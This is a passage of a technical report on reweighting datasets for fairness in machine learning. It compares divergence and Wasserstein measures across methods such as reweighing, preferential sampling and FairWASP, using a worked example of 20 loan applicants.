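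Several methods use a measure of change, usually Kullback–Leibler divergence. They mostly don't avoid the waste in reweighing, because reweighing is already the best possible correction by that measure.

The chain rule shows why, this time with the records split by group and outcome. One part of the divergence depends on the four totals, and the other is the average of the divergences within the four combinations. If the totals must be 4, 6, 4 and 6, the first part is fixed, and the second is zero exactly when all records in a combination get the same weight, which is what reweighing does. Reweighing therefore has the lowest KL divergence of any weights with those totals, 0.09 for the lender. It also has the lowest total variation distance, though other weights tie with it.

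Preferential sampling has a KL divergence of 0.28, three times that of reweighing, because it doubles some records and deletes others. KL divergence therefore ranks it well behind reweighing, although W1 ranks it well ahead. Both rankings are valid, because KL penalises uneven weights, which matter when a handful of records could dominate, while W1 penalises moving data long distances.

**Correcting biased labels.** Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, suppose that fair labels existed, or could have, and that someone who meant to be accurate but was biased recorded different ones. Their key assumption is that, among all labels with that amount of bias, the recorded labels are the closest to the fair ones in KL divergence.

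Under demographic parity, the recorded odds of approval at any given set of features therefore equal the fair odds multiplied by a constant that depends only on the group. Weights can undo that constant. For a group with coefficient λ, approved records get the weight e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and refused records get 1/(1 + e^λ). The algorithm starts with equal weights and trains a model. It then raises λ for any group the model approves too rarely, lowers λ for any group it approves too often, and repeats the process with the new weights.

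Jiang and Nachum prove that training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the fair labels, but with a somewhat different distribution of features. To bring both groups of the 20 applicants to 0.4, weights of this form must be 4/13 and 9/13 for approved and refused applicants in A, and 8/11 and 3/11 in B. Within each group, the ratio between the two weights is the same as in reweighing. But the groups' total weights are no longer equal, which shifts the distribution by raising group A's share of the dataset from 50% to 56%. Because moving mass between groups counts as a large distance, W1 comes to 1.5. Jiang and Nachum show that under mild conditions this shift doesn't bias the final classifier, but other users of the data would still inherit it.

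The lender's data also violate the assumption. If the cut-off at 8 is a strict rule, the odds of approval are zero below it and infinite above it, and multiplying them by a constant changes neither. A model that learns the cut-off will keep approving a fifth of group B whatever the weights, so the algorithm will keep raising λ, and the weights of refused applicants in B will approach zero. The KL divergence in this method describes how the labels became biased and doesn't limit the size of the correction.

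The results are good where the assumption is roughly true. Jiang and Nachum changed a random 20% of the training labels in a standard set of handwritten digits to "2". A model trained on the corrupted labels got 88.2% of the test digits right. With their weights it got 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. But on a dataset about crime in American communities, the weights cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.42 to 0.01 and raised the error rate from 11.6% to 30.1%. That error is measured against the recorded labels, so if those are biased, some of the increase comes from predictions that are right where the label is wrong, though we can't tell how much from these numbers alone.

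**Maximum entropy.** Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, look for a probability distribution over every possible combination of attributes, including combinations that no record has. They require the average of each attribute to take a chosen value. Among the distributions that comply, they pick the one with the lowest KL divergence from a starting distribution q, called the prior. The solution has the form

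$$p^*(\alpha) \propto q(\alpha)\, e^{\langle \lambda, \alpha\rangle},$$

where α is a combination of attributes and λ has one coefficient per attribute. So few coefficients keep the computation manageable even when the number of combinations is enormous.

The prior blends a uniform distribution over all combinations with a reweighted version of the data. For the 20 applicants, the reweighting rule gives the same weights as Kamiran and Calders's. The KL divergence therefore limits the distance from a prior that already includes a correction, rather than from the original data.

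The required averages may not pull the result back towards the original data, although Celis and colleagues expect them to. Their attributes are yes-or-no, so suppose the lender records only group, outcome, and whether the score is at least 8. The shares of group A, approvals and high scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 in the original data, and reweighing leaves all three unchanged. If the prior is the reweighted data with no uniform part, and the required averages are the original ones, the prior already meets every requirement, so the solution is the prior itself. Its divergence from the prior is zero, yet the data have moved just as far as under plain reweighing. Adding some of the uniform distribution to the prior makes the KL divergence from the original data infinite, as this report measures it, because it gives probability to cases the original data don't contain, such as an approved applicant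 with a score below 8.

**Keeping the weights even.** The entropy of a set of weights is highest when they are all equal. Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati (2023), in *Robust probabilistic inference via a constrained transport metric*, point out that maximising it is the same as minimising KL divergence from equal weights, since

$$KL = \ln n - H, \qquad H = -\sum_i \frac{\theta_i}{n} \ln \frac{\theta_i}{n}.$$

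High entropy is not evidence that a reweighting moved the data only a short distance. For the 20 applicants, reweighing keeps 97% of the maximum entropy, while preferential sampling keeps only 91% even though its W1 is half as large.

The same three researchers apply the idea to fairness in *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2024). They leave one group's records equally weighted and choose weights for the other group's while fitting a model. Their objective combines the model's error, the squared Wasserstein distance between the two groups' predictions, and the entropy of the weights. The Wasserstein distance here measures disparity between groups, so only the entropy term keeps the weights near their original values. A setting λ* balances the last two terms by multiplying the squared distance by 1 − λ* and the entropy by λ*.

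In a case study with 200 criminal defendants, this reweighting reduced the distance between the groups' predicted risk scores from 0.72 to 0.02. In another, on predicting depression from the speech of 107 people, the distance fell from 19.32 to 0.79. Both results used λ* = 0, which removes the entropy term. They are evidence that reweighting can bring the groups' predictions together, but they don't test how well the method works when the entropy term also restrains the weights.

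### Weights found by search

Other methods search for weights that make a particular model perform well. Xiong and colleagues count Li and Liu's influence-based weights (2022) among the earlier methods without a guarantee. An influence estimate approximates how much a trained model's fairness or error would change if one record counted slightly more. Weights chosen this way can treat a borderline record differently from a clear one, which reweighing can't. But influence depends on the model, and a record with strong influence may be anywhere in the data, so a small effect on one model's error doesn't limit W1.

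An adversarial method can move the data a long way by design. *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation* (Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues, 2023) keeps every minority record at weight 1 and reduces the majority's total weight until it equals the minority's. One neural network learns to distinguish the groups, and the method shifts majority weight towards the records that look most like the minority. It aims to make the Wasserstein distance between the groups small in the model's learned features.

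If a minority makes up a tenth of the data, giving the two groups equal total weight is alone enough to move 0.4 of the mass from the majority to the minority. The lender's metric counts a change of group as a distance of 10, so W1 would be at least 4.

The lender's groups are already equal in size, so all the movement comes from making A look like B. Suppose the method uses the scores directly and matches them as closely as it can. Group A has nobody below 4, so its applicant with score 4 gets a weight of 5 to represent everyone in B with a score from 0 to 4. The four applicants with scores of 10 to 13 get a weight of 0. The distance between the groups' scores drops from 4.0 to 1.0. The data now satisfy demographic parity, but only because group A's approval rate drops to 0.2. Group B's rate doesn't change.

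Here are the four sets of weights side by side, each of which brings the gap in approval rates to zero.

| Weights | TV | KL | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential sampling | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| Reweighing | 0.20 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Jiang and Nachum's form | 0.21 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Group A matched to B's scores | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.7 |

Total variation barely distinguishes them, although W1 nearly triples from the first row to the last.

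Zhao and colleagues do cap the sum of squared differences between the majority's weights and their average, with a setting T, so that the method doesn't discard too many records. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this limits total variation within the majority group to half the square root of the product of T and the ratio of majority to minority records. If the majority is nine times as large and T is 0.01, the limit is 0.15. A tight enough cap would rule out the weight of 5 above, but it would still permit any move between distant records that kept the weights even.

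Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, use a genetic algorithm to choose the weights. Each candidate is a list of weights between 0 and 2, one for each combination of group and outcome. The algorithm trains a model with each list, scores the model on predictive performance and fairness, and recombines the better lists over 50 generations. When the two scores were accuracy and demographic parity, the evolved weights gave significantly better trade-offs on 10 of 11 datasets than both equal weights and weights from Kamiran and Calders's formula.

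The comparison somewhat favours the search. Each run of the search tried 1,000 lists of weights, while the formula's weights stayed the same across 1,000 reruns with different random seeds, and the measure of success rewards a wide range of trade-offs. Still, searching for weights that suit a model probably does help that model.

Neither score includes the distance from the original data, and the range from 0 to 2 limits that distance only weakly because the weights don't have to average 1. The algorithm could give every approved applicant a weight of 0 and every refused applicant a weight of 2. For the lender, that would remove 0.4 of the mass and leave only refusals. A model trained on this dataset would refuse everybody, achieving perfect demographic parity and matching 12 of the lender's 20 decisions. The search would discard these weights only if it found others that did at least as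 well on both scores and better on one.

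## Choosing the fairness constraint and the ground cost

None of the methods so far finds the smallest movement of data that would make the outcomes fair enough. To compute weights that achieve this, a data team must first decide how far the groups' outcome rates may still differ and what ground cost to assign to each kind of change to the data. Both decisions affect which applicants get less weight, sometimes in ways the team didn't intend.

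### A ratio to a target rate

Xiong and colleagues compare each group's outcome rate p, after weighting, with a target rate q. They measure the departure as

$$J(p,q) = \max\left\{\frac{p}{q}-1,\ \frac{q}{p}-1\right\},$$

and J may not exceed the tolerance ε for any group or outcome. With a target of 0.4 and ε = 0.05, a group's approval rate must lie between 0.4/1.05 = 0.381 and 0.4 × 1.05 = 0.42. The same condition on refusals, whose target is 0.6, only requires an approval rate between 0.37 and 0.429, so it adds nothing. Xiong and colleagues note that half of the conditions are redundant whenever there are just two outcomes.

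This is a tight tolerance for the 20 applicants. If each group keeps its total weight of 10, its approved applicants must have a total weight between 3.81 and 4.2. The only whole number in that range is 4, so a team that deletes and duplicates whole records has to reach exact parity. A team that uses fractional weights can stop short of exact parity, which lowers the smallest possible W1 from 0.5 to 0.44.

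Because the tolerance is a ratio, the range of allowed rates narrows as the target rate falls. If 2% of people get the favourable outcome, ε = 0.05 allows rates from 1.9% to 2.1%, a difference that may be undetectable in a small dataset.

*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) uses |p/q − 1| instead. This allows rates from 0.38 to 0.42 in the same example, so the two measures hardly differ at small tolerances. At ε = 1, however, |p/q − 1| would allow a group to have no approvals, while the symmetric measure would still require a rate of at least 0.2. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets* also uses |p/q − 1|.

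Either measure gives a constraint that is linear in the weights, which makes the later computation much easier. The symmetric condition is the same as

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \le \frac{p}{q} \le 1+\varepsilon.$$

The rate p is the total weight of the records with group d and outcome y, divided by the total weight of group d. Multiplying through by q and by the group's total weight gives

$$\frac{q}{1+\varepsilon}\sum_{i:\,d_i=d}\theta_i \;\le\; \sum_{i:\,d_i=d,\;y_i=y}\theta_i \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\,q\sum_{i:\,d_i=d}\theta_i.$$

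Since q and ε are known numbers, every term is a constant times a sum of weights. In Calmon and colleagues' version, 1 − ε replaces 1/(1 + ε) on the left.

### A fixed target or equality between groups

Xiong and colleagues set the target to the overall outcome rate in the original data, which is 0.4 for the lender. Calmon and colleagues do the same in one experiment but warn that it may perpetuate bias in the original data. They consider how to choose a fairer target largely an open question.

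The Wasserstein distance doesn't determine which group's approval rate should change. Raising group B's rate from 0.2 to 0.6, to match group A, requires a W1 of at least 0.7, and so does cutting group A's rate from 0.6 to 0.2, to match group B. The first correction adds four approvals and the second removes four, and somebody has to decide which is acceptable.

The alternative is pairwise parity, which requires the groups' rates to be close to each other but leaves their common level open. The least-distance correction then uses the level that moves the data least. For the lender that level is 0.4, because the groups mirror each other. If group B were twice as large, with two copies of every record, the overall approval rate would be 0.333, but the correction would lower it to 0.3 only because that common rate requires the least movement.

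The two forms also need different tolerances. If every group is within a factor of 1.05 of a fixed target, two groups can differ by a factor of 1.05² = 1.1025. Xiong and colleagues prove that a pairwise tolerance of ε is equivalent to keeping every group within a tolerance of √(1+ε) − 1 of some common target. For ε = 0.05, the tolerance around the target is about 0.025.

Pairwise parity isn't linear in the weights in general. Each group's rate is divided by that group's total weight, so clearing the fractions produces products of weights. Xiong and colleagues handle this by searching over possible targets. If the team fixes each group's total weight in advance, the denominators are constants and the constraint becomes linear.

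Sometimes a legal rule can guide the choice of tolerance. Calmon and colleagues mention the American "80% rule", under which a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. This gives a pairwise tolerance of 0.25 on approvals. The lender is far outside it, since one group's approval rate of 0.2 is a third of the other's 0.6. Applying the same tolerance to refusals as well, as Xiong and colleagues do, can be much stricter than the rule. Approval rates of 0.95 and 0.90 easily satisfy the 80% rule, but the corresponding refusal rates of 0.05 and 0.10 differ by a factor of two, which exceeds the tolerance.

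With several sensitive attributes, the team must also decide whether to compare every combination, such as each sex within each race, or one attribute at a time. Calmon and colleagues compare combinations because doing so is more stringent, though they note that legal rules tend to apply to each attribute separately.

### Criteria that need only the recorded data

If a team considers some reasons for a difference in outcomes legitimate, it can require parity within strata, which are sets of records that share a value of some feature. Calmon and colleagues give the example of comparing incomes among people with the same education, and they caution that each stratum must contain enough people for a sound comparison. The constraint keeps the linear form above, but each sum covers the records in one group and one stratum, and each stratum has its own target.

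For the lender, this choice determines whether there is anything to correct. Both groups have applicants with scores from 4 to 9, and the lender treated the groups identically at each of those scores. Parity within scores therefore already holds, so the least-distance correction leaves every weight at 1. A team that thinks the scores are biased will not be satisfied with this result.

Conditional independence is a similar requirement without preset targets. Two variables x and y are conditionally independent given z if, once z is known, x gives no further information about y. For a corrected distribution Q, this means

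$$Q(x,y,z)\,Q(z) = Q(x,z)\,Q(y,z).$$

Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTClean*, look for the lowest-cost change to a dataset that satisfies this equation. Both sides multiply unknown shares together, so the constraint is quadratic, and such problems are NP-hard in general. Their faster method alternates between finding a low-cost transport plan to a distribution that satisfies the equation and replacing that distribution with one closer to where the plan has moved the data. They prove that this method converges, but the solution it reaches may not have the lowest cost.

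In its application to fairness, OTClean calls a feature admissible if it is acceptable for the sensitive attribute to affect decisions through it. In a census dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute, it treats occupation, education, working hours and age as admissible and marital status as inadmissible. It then makes marital status independent of sex given the admissible features. Its ground cost keeps sex and the admissible features fixed, so the correction changes marital status. On this dataset and one about criminal defendants, models trained on the corrected data were at least as fair as models trained on data repaired by earlier methods, and better at ranking people by their likely outcome.

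Equalised odds is different because it concerns a model's errors. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, state it in terms of a classifier's output h(X). For two groups, exact equality means

$$P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y, D=A) = P(h(X)=1 \mid Y=y, D=B), \qquad y = 0, 1.$$

A dataset contains recorded decisions Y but no predictions from a classifier h. Using Y in place of the predictions would make every error rate zero, so the equation requiring equal error rates would hold for any dataset, however unequal its outcomes. Calmon and colleagues therefore treat error rates as less relevant to pre-processing.

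A team that already has a model could add its predictions to the dataset as another column and choose weights that equalise them across groups within each recorded outcome. With fixed targets, this constraint would also be linear. But it would cover only that model's predictions, and retraining on the reweighted data would produce a different model.

### Pricing a change of group or outcome

Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification*, build their ground cost from the same three parts as the lender's:

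$$c = \lVert x-x'\rVert + \kappa_D\,|d-d'| + \kappa_Y\,|y-y'|.$$

Here κ_D is the ground cost of changing group and κ_Y the ground cost of changing outcome, with both variables coded as 0 or 1. They want to train a model that works on data somewhat different from its training set, so they interpret each cost as trust in the recorded value. *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2021) likewise recommends finite costs when recorded groups or outcomes contain errors.

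In a fairness correction, the ground cost represents how reluctant the team is to make a deliberate change. For outcomes, the two interpretations mostly agree, since a team that distrusts past decisions has reason to assign a low ground cost to changing them. For groups, they can conflict, because the team may not want a correction that substitutes people in one group for people in another, even if the lender sometimes recorded the wrong group.

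The lender's cost of 10 for changing group prevents this. Suppose the team deletes the approved applicant with score 8 in group A and duplicates the approved applicant with score 8 in group B. Only the group differs, so the cost is 10 per unit of mass and W1 is 0.50. If the team cuts the group cost to 1, W1 falls to 0.05. That is half the distance of the lowest-cost move within group B, which replaces a refused applicant with score 7 with an approved one with score 8. The swap between groups also narrows the gap in approval rates slightly more, to 0.28 instead of 0.30, but it leaves group A with only nine of the 20 records.

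The lower ground cost also reduces the smallest W1 needed for exact parity from 0.5 to 0.2. As with a low ground cost for changing the outcome, this does not strengthen the guarantee, because a model that uses group may need a Lipschitz constant up to ten times larger.

A team can forbid a change by giving it an infinite ground cost, but it can't do this for both group and outcome and still correct the disparity. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that every distribution at a finite distance from the original then has the same share of each combination of group and outcome. The lender's approval rates would stay at 0.6 and 0.2.

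Setting only the cost of changing group to infinity works well, since it keeps each group's share of the dataset fixed and moves mass only within groups. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) explains that if only the cost of changing outcome is infinite, mass can spread across features but can't switch from one outcome to the other. The lowest-cost way to equalise approval rates is then to move approvals from group A to group B. When changing group costs 10, this has the odd effect of shrinking group A from half of the lender's dataset to a third. Xiong and colleagues' constraint permits this because it requires only that the weights sum to n.

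### A cost on features alone

If the ground cost has no term for outcomes, records that differ only in outcome are at distance 0, and the guarantee about loss fails. A correction that can edit outcomes could then reverse every decision in the dataset with a W1 of 0, and a model that used to get every decision right would get every one wrong.

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) derives a formula for the highest average loss that a logistic regression can have on any dataset within a given W1 distance of the original. Each record contributes either the loss with its recorded outcome or the loss with the opposite outcome minus a multiple of the ground cost of changing the outcome, whichever is larger.

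As the ground cost of flipping an outcome becomes infinite, the opposite outcome drops out of the problem, leaving ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The paper requires this cost to be positive. If it were zero, every record would contribute the worse of its two possible losses, however small W1 is. Training against that worst case would produce a model that ignores the features and predicts a probability of 0.5 for everyone, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

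### Scaling and categories

The ground cost depends on the units used for each feature. If the lender had used a scale from 0 to 1,300 instead of 0 to 13, the step from a score of 7 to 8 would cost 100 instead of 1. If the other costs stayed the same, a change of group would still cost 10, less than any change in score. The lowest-cost corrections would then move records between groups.

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues do this and then use straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Standardising removes the effect of units, but it also means that each feature's standard deviation, rather than a deliberate choice, determines how heavily a change in that feature counts.

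If the lender's team standardises score, outcome and group in this way, with outcome and group coded as 0 or 1, the standard deviations are 3.5 for score, 0.49 for outcome and 0.5 for group. A change of outcome now has the same ground cost as a change of about seven points in score, up from one. A change of group is also equivalent to seven points, down from ten. For a minority that made up 1% of a dataset, the ground cost of a change of group would be ten standard deviations instead of two, because the group is small.

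Straight-line distance also shrinks the relative difference in cost between moves that share a large component. When the approved 8 gains the weight, the cost of deleting the refused 0 in group B was originally 4.5 times that of deleting the refused 7. Under the standardised cost the ratio is only 1.5, because the change of outcome dominates both moves.

The table shows the least-distance way to bring both groups to an approval rate of exactly 0.4 under four ground costs, allowing fractional weights.

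| Ground cost | Scores that lose weight | Scores that gain weight | W1 | Group A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1, group 10 | A: 8, 9; B: 6, 7 | A: 7; B: 8 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| Outcome 1, group 1 | A: 8, 9; B: two records' worth from 4 to 7 | A: the same scores that B loses; B: 8, 9 | 0.20 | 1/2 |
| Outcome infinite, group 10 | A: 8, 9, 10, part of 11 | B: 8, 9 | 1.75 | 1/3 |
| All three standardised | A: 8, 9, 10, part of 11 | B: 8, 9 | 0.34 | 1/3 |

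The W1 values in different rows aren't comparable, because each row uses a different ground cost. The corrections are quite different, even though the data and fairness constraint are the same in every row. Standardising everything, which looks neutral, produces the same weights as forbidding changes of outcome. A team can keep group sizes fixed under any ground cost by adding a linear constraint on each group's total weight.

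Categorical features, such as occupation, have no natural unit. Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, give each numerical feature a price per unit and each categorical feature a single price for any change. They derive the prices from how likely a recorded value is to shift. If a feature has k categories and keeps its value with probability ρ, its price is

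$$\delta = \ln\frac{\rho\,(k-1)}{1-\rho}.$$

With two categories and ρ = 0.9, the ground cost is ln 9, or about 2.2. With ρ = 0.5 it is zero, because both categories are then equally likely. For a numerical feature that stays within u units of its recorded value with probability ρ, the cost per unit is −ln(1 − ρ)/u. If a score has a 90% chance of being within two points of its recorded value, changing it would cost about 1.15 per point. These costs reflect how reliable the records are, not how much harm a deliberate change would do, so a fairness team could start from them but would still need to review them.

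Calmon and colleagues instead set penalties by judgement, for a method that alters records. In their data on criminal defendants, moving to the next category of age or of prior offences has a penalty of 1, and a jump of more than one category has a penalty of 10,000. Changing the outcome from reoffended to not reoffended has a penalty of 2, but the reverse has a penalty of 10,000. This cost depends on the direction of the move, so it isn't a distance. The limit on how far averages can shift still holds, because its one-line proof doesn't use symmetry, but the Lipschitz constant has to hold for the direction with the lower penalty between each pair of records.

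Pirhadi and colleagues also try learning the distance from the data, choosing the one that best predicts the outcome from nearby records. This avoids arbitrary units, but it poses a risk for a fairness correction. If past decisions were biased, the learned distance will give heavy weight to the features behind that bias.

### The law on altering records

Xiong and colleagues' warning about altering customer or patient records is based on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American health privacy law HIPAA. They cite no provision of either, so the warning is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that such changes are unlawful. The most relevant parts are probably Article 5 of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, and the HIPAA Security Rule, which requires electronic health information to be protected from improper alteration. Both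 are clearly relevant to overwriting the record that a bank or hospital uses to deal with a person. It is less clear that they forbid a separate altered copy used only to train models, and the answer may depend on whether anyone can still identify the people in it. Weighting avoids this question but raises another, because the weights depend on group membership. Xiong and colleagues point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits the use of protected features in credit approvals, so a lender would need advice on whether such weights count as a use of those features.

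## Computing the weights that move the data least

FairWASP, which Xiong and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, finds the least-distance weights, meaning those that meet the fairness constraint with the smallest W1 distance from the original dataset. The search over all possible weightings reduces to finding a few Lagrange multipliers. For the 20 applicants, the calculation can be done by hand.

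### A linear program over transport plans

The unknown is the transport plan. It is easier here to count mass in records, so that each record starts with 1 instead of 1/n and the plan's total cost is n times W1. The problem is then

$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij}=1, \qquad \sum_j a_{kj}\,\theta_j \ge 0, \qquad \theta_j=\sum_i P_{ij}.$$

As before, the plan must send out all of each record's mass, and the mass that arrives at record j is that record's new weight. The middle condition is fairness constraint k with all its terms on one side, so every $a_{kj}$ is a known number. The weights add up to n automatically because the plan moves n records' worth of mass.

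For the lender, with a target of 0.4 and ε = 0, approved applicants must hold exactly 0.4 of each group's weight. This is the same as

$$0.6 \times (\text{approved weight}) = 0.4 \times (\text{refused weight}).$$

The objective and all the constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves routinely. The difficulty is its size, because the plan has one unknown for every pair of records. That makes 400 unknowns for the 20 applicants and almost 164 million for a dataset of 12,800 records.

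### The least-distance weights for the 20 applicants

Each group has ten records, so a rate of 0.4 means four approvals. Group A has six, so two records' worth of weight must move from approval to refusal. Group B has two, so the same amount must move the other way. Records in different groups are at least 10 apart, so it makes sense to look for moves within each group first.

In group B, the shortest move takes the refused applicant with score 7 to the approved applicant with score 8, a transport distance of 2. The next shortest moves the refused applicant with score 6, a distance of 3. In group A, the approved applicants with scores 8 and 9 can both move to the refused applicant with score 7.

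| Group | Record that loses its weight | Record that gains it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approved, score 8 | Refused, score 7 | 2 |
| A | Approved, score 9 | Refused, score 7 | 3 |
| B | Refused, score 7 | Approved, score 8 | 2 |
| B | Refused, score 6 | Approved, score 8 | 3 |

The four records on the left get weight 0, and the refused 7 in group A and the approved 8 in group B get weight 3 each. The distances add up to 10, so W1 is 10/20 = 0.5. Reweighing gives the same approval rates and the same total variation distance of 0.2, but its W1 is 1.2.

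The change affects only borderline cases, namely group A's two weakest approvals and group B's two strongest refusals. The mean scores change little, from 8.5 to 8.2 in group A and from 4.5 to 4.8 in group B. In a dataset with many features, a record is borderline if it has a close neighbour in the same group with the opposite outcome.

Kamiran and Calders's preferential sampling deletes the same four records but spreads the added weight over four people instead of two, because it moves each record to the bottom of its ranking after duplicating it. The mass therefore travels one point further in each group, so the W1 is 0.6.

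That extra distance allows more even weights. The least-distance weights put 30% of the dataset's total weight on two people, and three quarters of the approved weight in group B on one applicant, so a mistake in that applicant's file would count three times. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises uneven weights, is 0.33, compared with 0.28 for preferential sampling.

If a data team capped every weight at 2, the least-distance weights for the 20 applicants would be the same as those of preferential sampling. But a cap adds one constraint per record, and FairWASP is fast because it has only a few constraints.

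### Replacing the fairness constraints with prices

The fairness constraints are the only thing that ties the records' moves together. Without them, each record's mass could go wherever was cheapest, whatever the others did. FairWASP removes them and instead puts a price $\lambda_k$ on each one. Sending mass to record j now has the adjusted cost

$$c_{ij} - \sum_k \lambda_k a_{kj}.$$

The Lagrange multipliers lower the transport cost to a destination that helps meet a constraint and raise it for one that works against it. The remaining conditions only require each record to send out all its mass. So for fixed multipliers, each record independently sends all its mass to the destination with the lowest adjusted cost.

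Two groups and two outcomes give eight inequalities. Half are redundant, which leaves an upper and a lower limit on each group's approval rate. At ε = 0 the two limits coincide, so each group needs only one Lagrange multiplier, which can be positive or negative.

If the Lagrange multiplier for group B is 3.5, the method subtracts 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1 from the distance to an approved destination in that group and adds 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4 to the distance to a refused one. Each refused applicant's record either stays put, for an adjusted distance of 1.4, or moves to the approved 8, for the distance moved minus 2.1.

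| Refused applicant in B | Cost of staying | Cost of moving to the approved 8 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 7 | 1.4 | 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 | Moves |
| Score 6 | 1.4 | 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 | Moves |
| Score 5 | 1.4 | 4 − 2.1 = 1.9 | Stays |
| Scores 0 to 4 | 1.4 | 2.9 or more | Stays |

The two approved applicants stay where they are, at −2.1 each. In group A, the surcharge applies to approvals and the discount to refusals, so by symmetry the approved 8 and 9 move to the refused 7. These are the moves found above.

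We can also use the prices to prove that no other weights move the data less. In group B, the lowest adjusted costs add up to −0.1 + 0.9 + 6 × 1.4 − 2 × 2.1 = 5. Group A's also add up to 5, so the total is 10. For any weights that satisfy parity, the discounts and surcharges cancel, so the plan's adjusted cost equals its true cost. That cost is at least 10, the total when every record is given its lowest-cost option. The minimum W1 is therefore 10/20 = 0.5. The proof also covers fractional weights and moves between groups.

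For any prices, the sum of the lowest adjusted costs is a lower limit on n·W1. The dual problem is to find the prices that make this limit as high as possible:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \sum_i \min_j \Big( c_{ij} - \sum_k \lambda_k a_{kj} \Big).$$

Strong duality for linear programs guarantees that the highest lower bound from the dual problem equals the true minimum. FairWASP can therefore search over a few dual variables instead of millions of possible moves.

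### Searching for the prices

After each trial, the resulting assignments of records show whether to raise or lower the multipliers. If the right multiplier for group B is between 0 and 9, the search first tries 4.5, then keeps trying the middle of the remaining range.

- At 4.5, the refused applicants with scores 7, 6 and 5 all move. Group B's approval rate becomes 0.5, which is too high, so the search discards every price above 4.5.
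- At 2.25, only the applicant with score 7 moves. The rate is 0.3, which is too low, so the search discards every price below 2.25.
- At 3.375, the applicants with scores 7 and 6 move, the rate is 0.4, and the search is over.

With several multipliers, each trial gives one such error per constraint. Together, the errors define a plane through the trial point, and every optimal set of multipliers lies on one side of the plane or on it. The search discards the other side, which is why this is called a cutting-plane method. FairWASP places each new trial at the analytic centre of the remaining region, a point well away from all its edges, so that each cut removes a good part of the region. It normally stops when the relative gap between the current plan's objective value and the lower bound from the current multipliers is at most 0.001.

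### Time and memory

Xiong and colleagues avoid most of the computation by noting that the amount added to or subtracted from the distance to a destination depends only on the destination's group and outcome. Among all the approved applicants in group B, the best destination for a given record is therefore always the nearest one. With two groups and two outcomes there are four combinations, so each record needs just four distances, whatever these adjustments are.

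FairWASP first computes all n² distances and keeps the n·g it needs, where g is the number of combinations. For 12,800 records and four combinations, it keeps 51,200 of nearly 164 million distances. Evaluating each trial set of dual variables then takes time proportional to n·g. The table gives Xiong and colleagues' comparison of FairWASP with three general methods for linear programs, leaving out constant factors.

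| Method | Convergence | Work per step | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairWASP | Fast | n·g | n·g |
| Simplex | Slow | n³ | n² |
| Interior point | Fast | n³ | n² |
| Primal-dual hybrid gradient | Slow | n² | n² |

Leaving out some logarithmic factors, their limit on FairWASP's total work is

$$n^2 + g^2\, n \log(R/\delta),$$

where R limits the size of the optimal prices and δ is the required accuracy. They derive this limit for the cutting-plane method with the best known theoretical speed, but their software uses the analytic-centre version. The limit therefore doesn't strictly apply to the program that they tested.

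For very large datasets, computing the initial n² distances becomes the bottleneck. If a five-second run on 12,800 records were spent entirely on this step, a million records would take about eight and a half hours. *Fair Wasserstein Coresets*, from the same research group, adapts the price search to use a small set of artificial records as destinations. With 250 of them, the first step needs only 250 distances per original record. But the method has to repeat the search each time it improves the artificial records, and a run on a million original records still took about 14 hours.

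### The speed test

Xiong and colleagues compared FairWASP with Gurobi and Mosek, two leading commercial solvers. They generated data for two groups with two features, one of which was always zero in one group and spread between 0 and 10 in the other. The outcome depended on the sum of the features plus noise. They repeatedly doubled the number of records, from 100 to 12,800, ran five trials at each size, and set ε = 0.05. Each program ran on one processor thread with a one-hour limit.

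FairWASP solved every problem within five seconds. Both commercial solvers ran out of time at 12,800 records. When Xiong and colleagues also required whole-number weights, neither commercial solver finished within an hour, even with 100 records.

FairWASP stopped at its gap of 0.001, while the solvers ran at their stricter default settings. Xiong and colleagues say the solvers would still have been much slower at a lower accuracy. They also checked FairWASP's answers at sizes from 100 to 6,400. Its objective values were close to Gurobi's, but its weights sometimes violated the fairness constraint slightly.

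A more important difference is that the solvers received the full n×n program. The observation about nearest records would have helped them too. Keeping only each record's nearest destination in each combination leaves 51,200 unknowns for 12,800 records, a size that general solvers handle routinely. The test therefore shows that FairWASP's reformulation is very valuable, but not how much the cutting-plane search adds. A team without the FairWASP code could probably solve the smaller program quickly with an ordinary solver.

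### Searching over the target rate

FairWASP-PW, the variant for pairwise parity, adds an outer search over the target. It computes the least-distance weights for each trial target as before, then looks for the target with the lowest W1. The results for the 20 applicants at ε = 0 are as follows.

| Common approval rate | Approvals removed in A | Approvals added in B | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |
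| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.55 |
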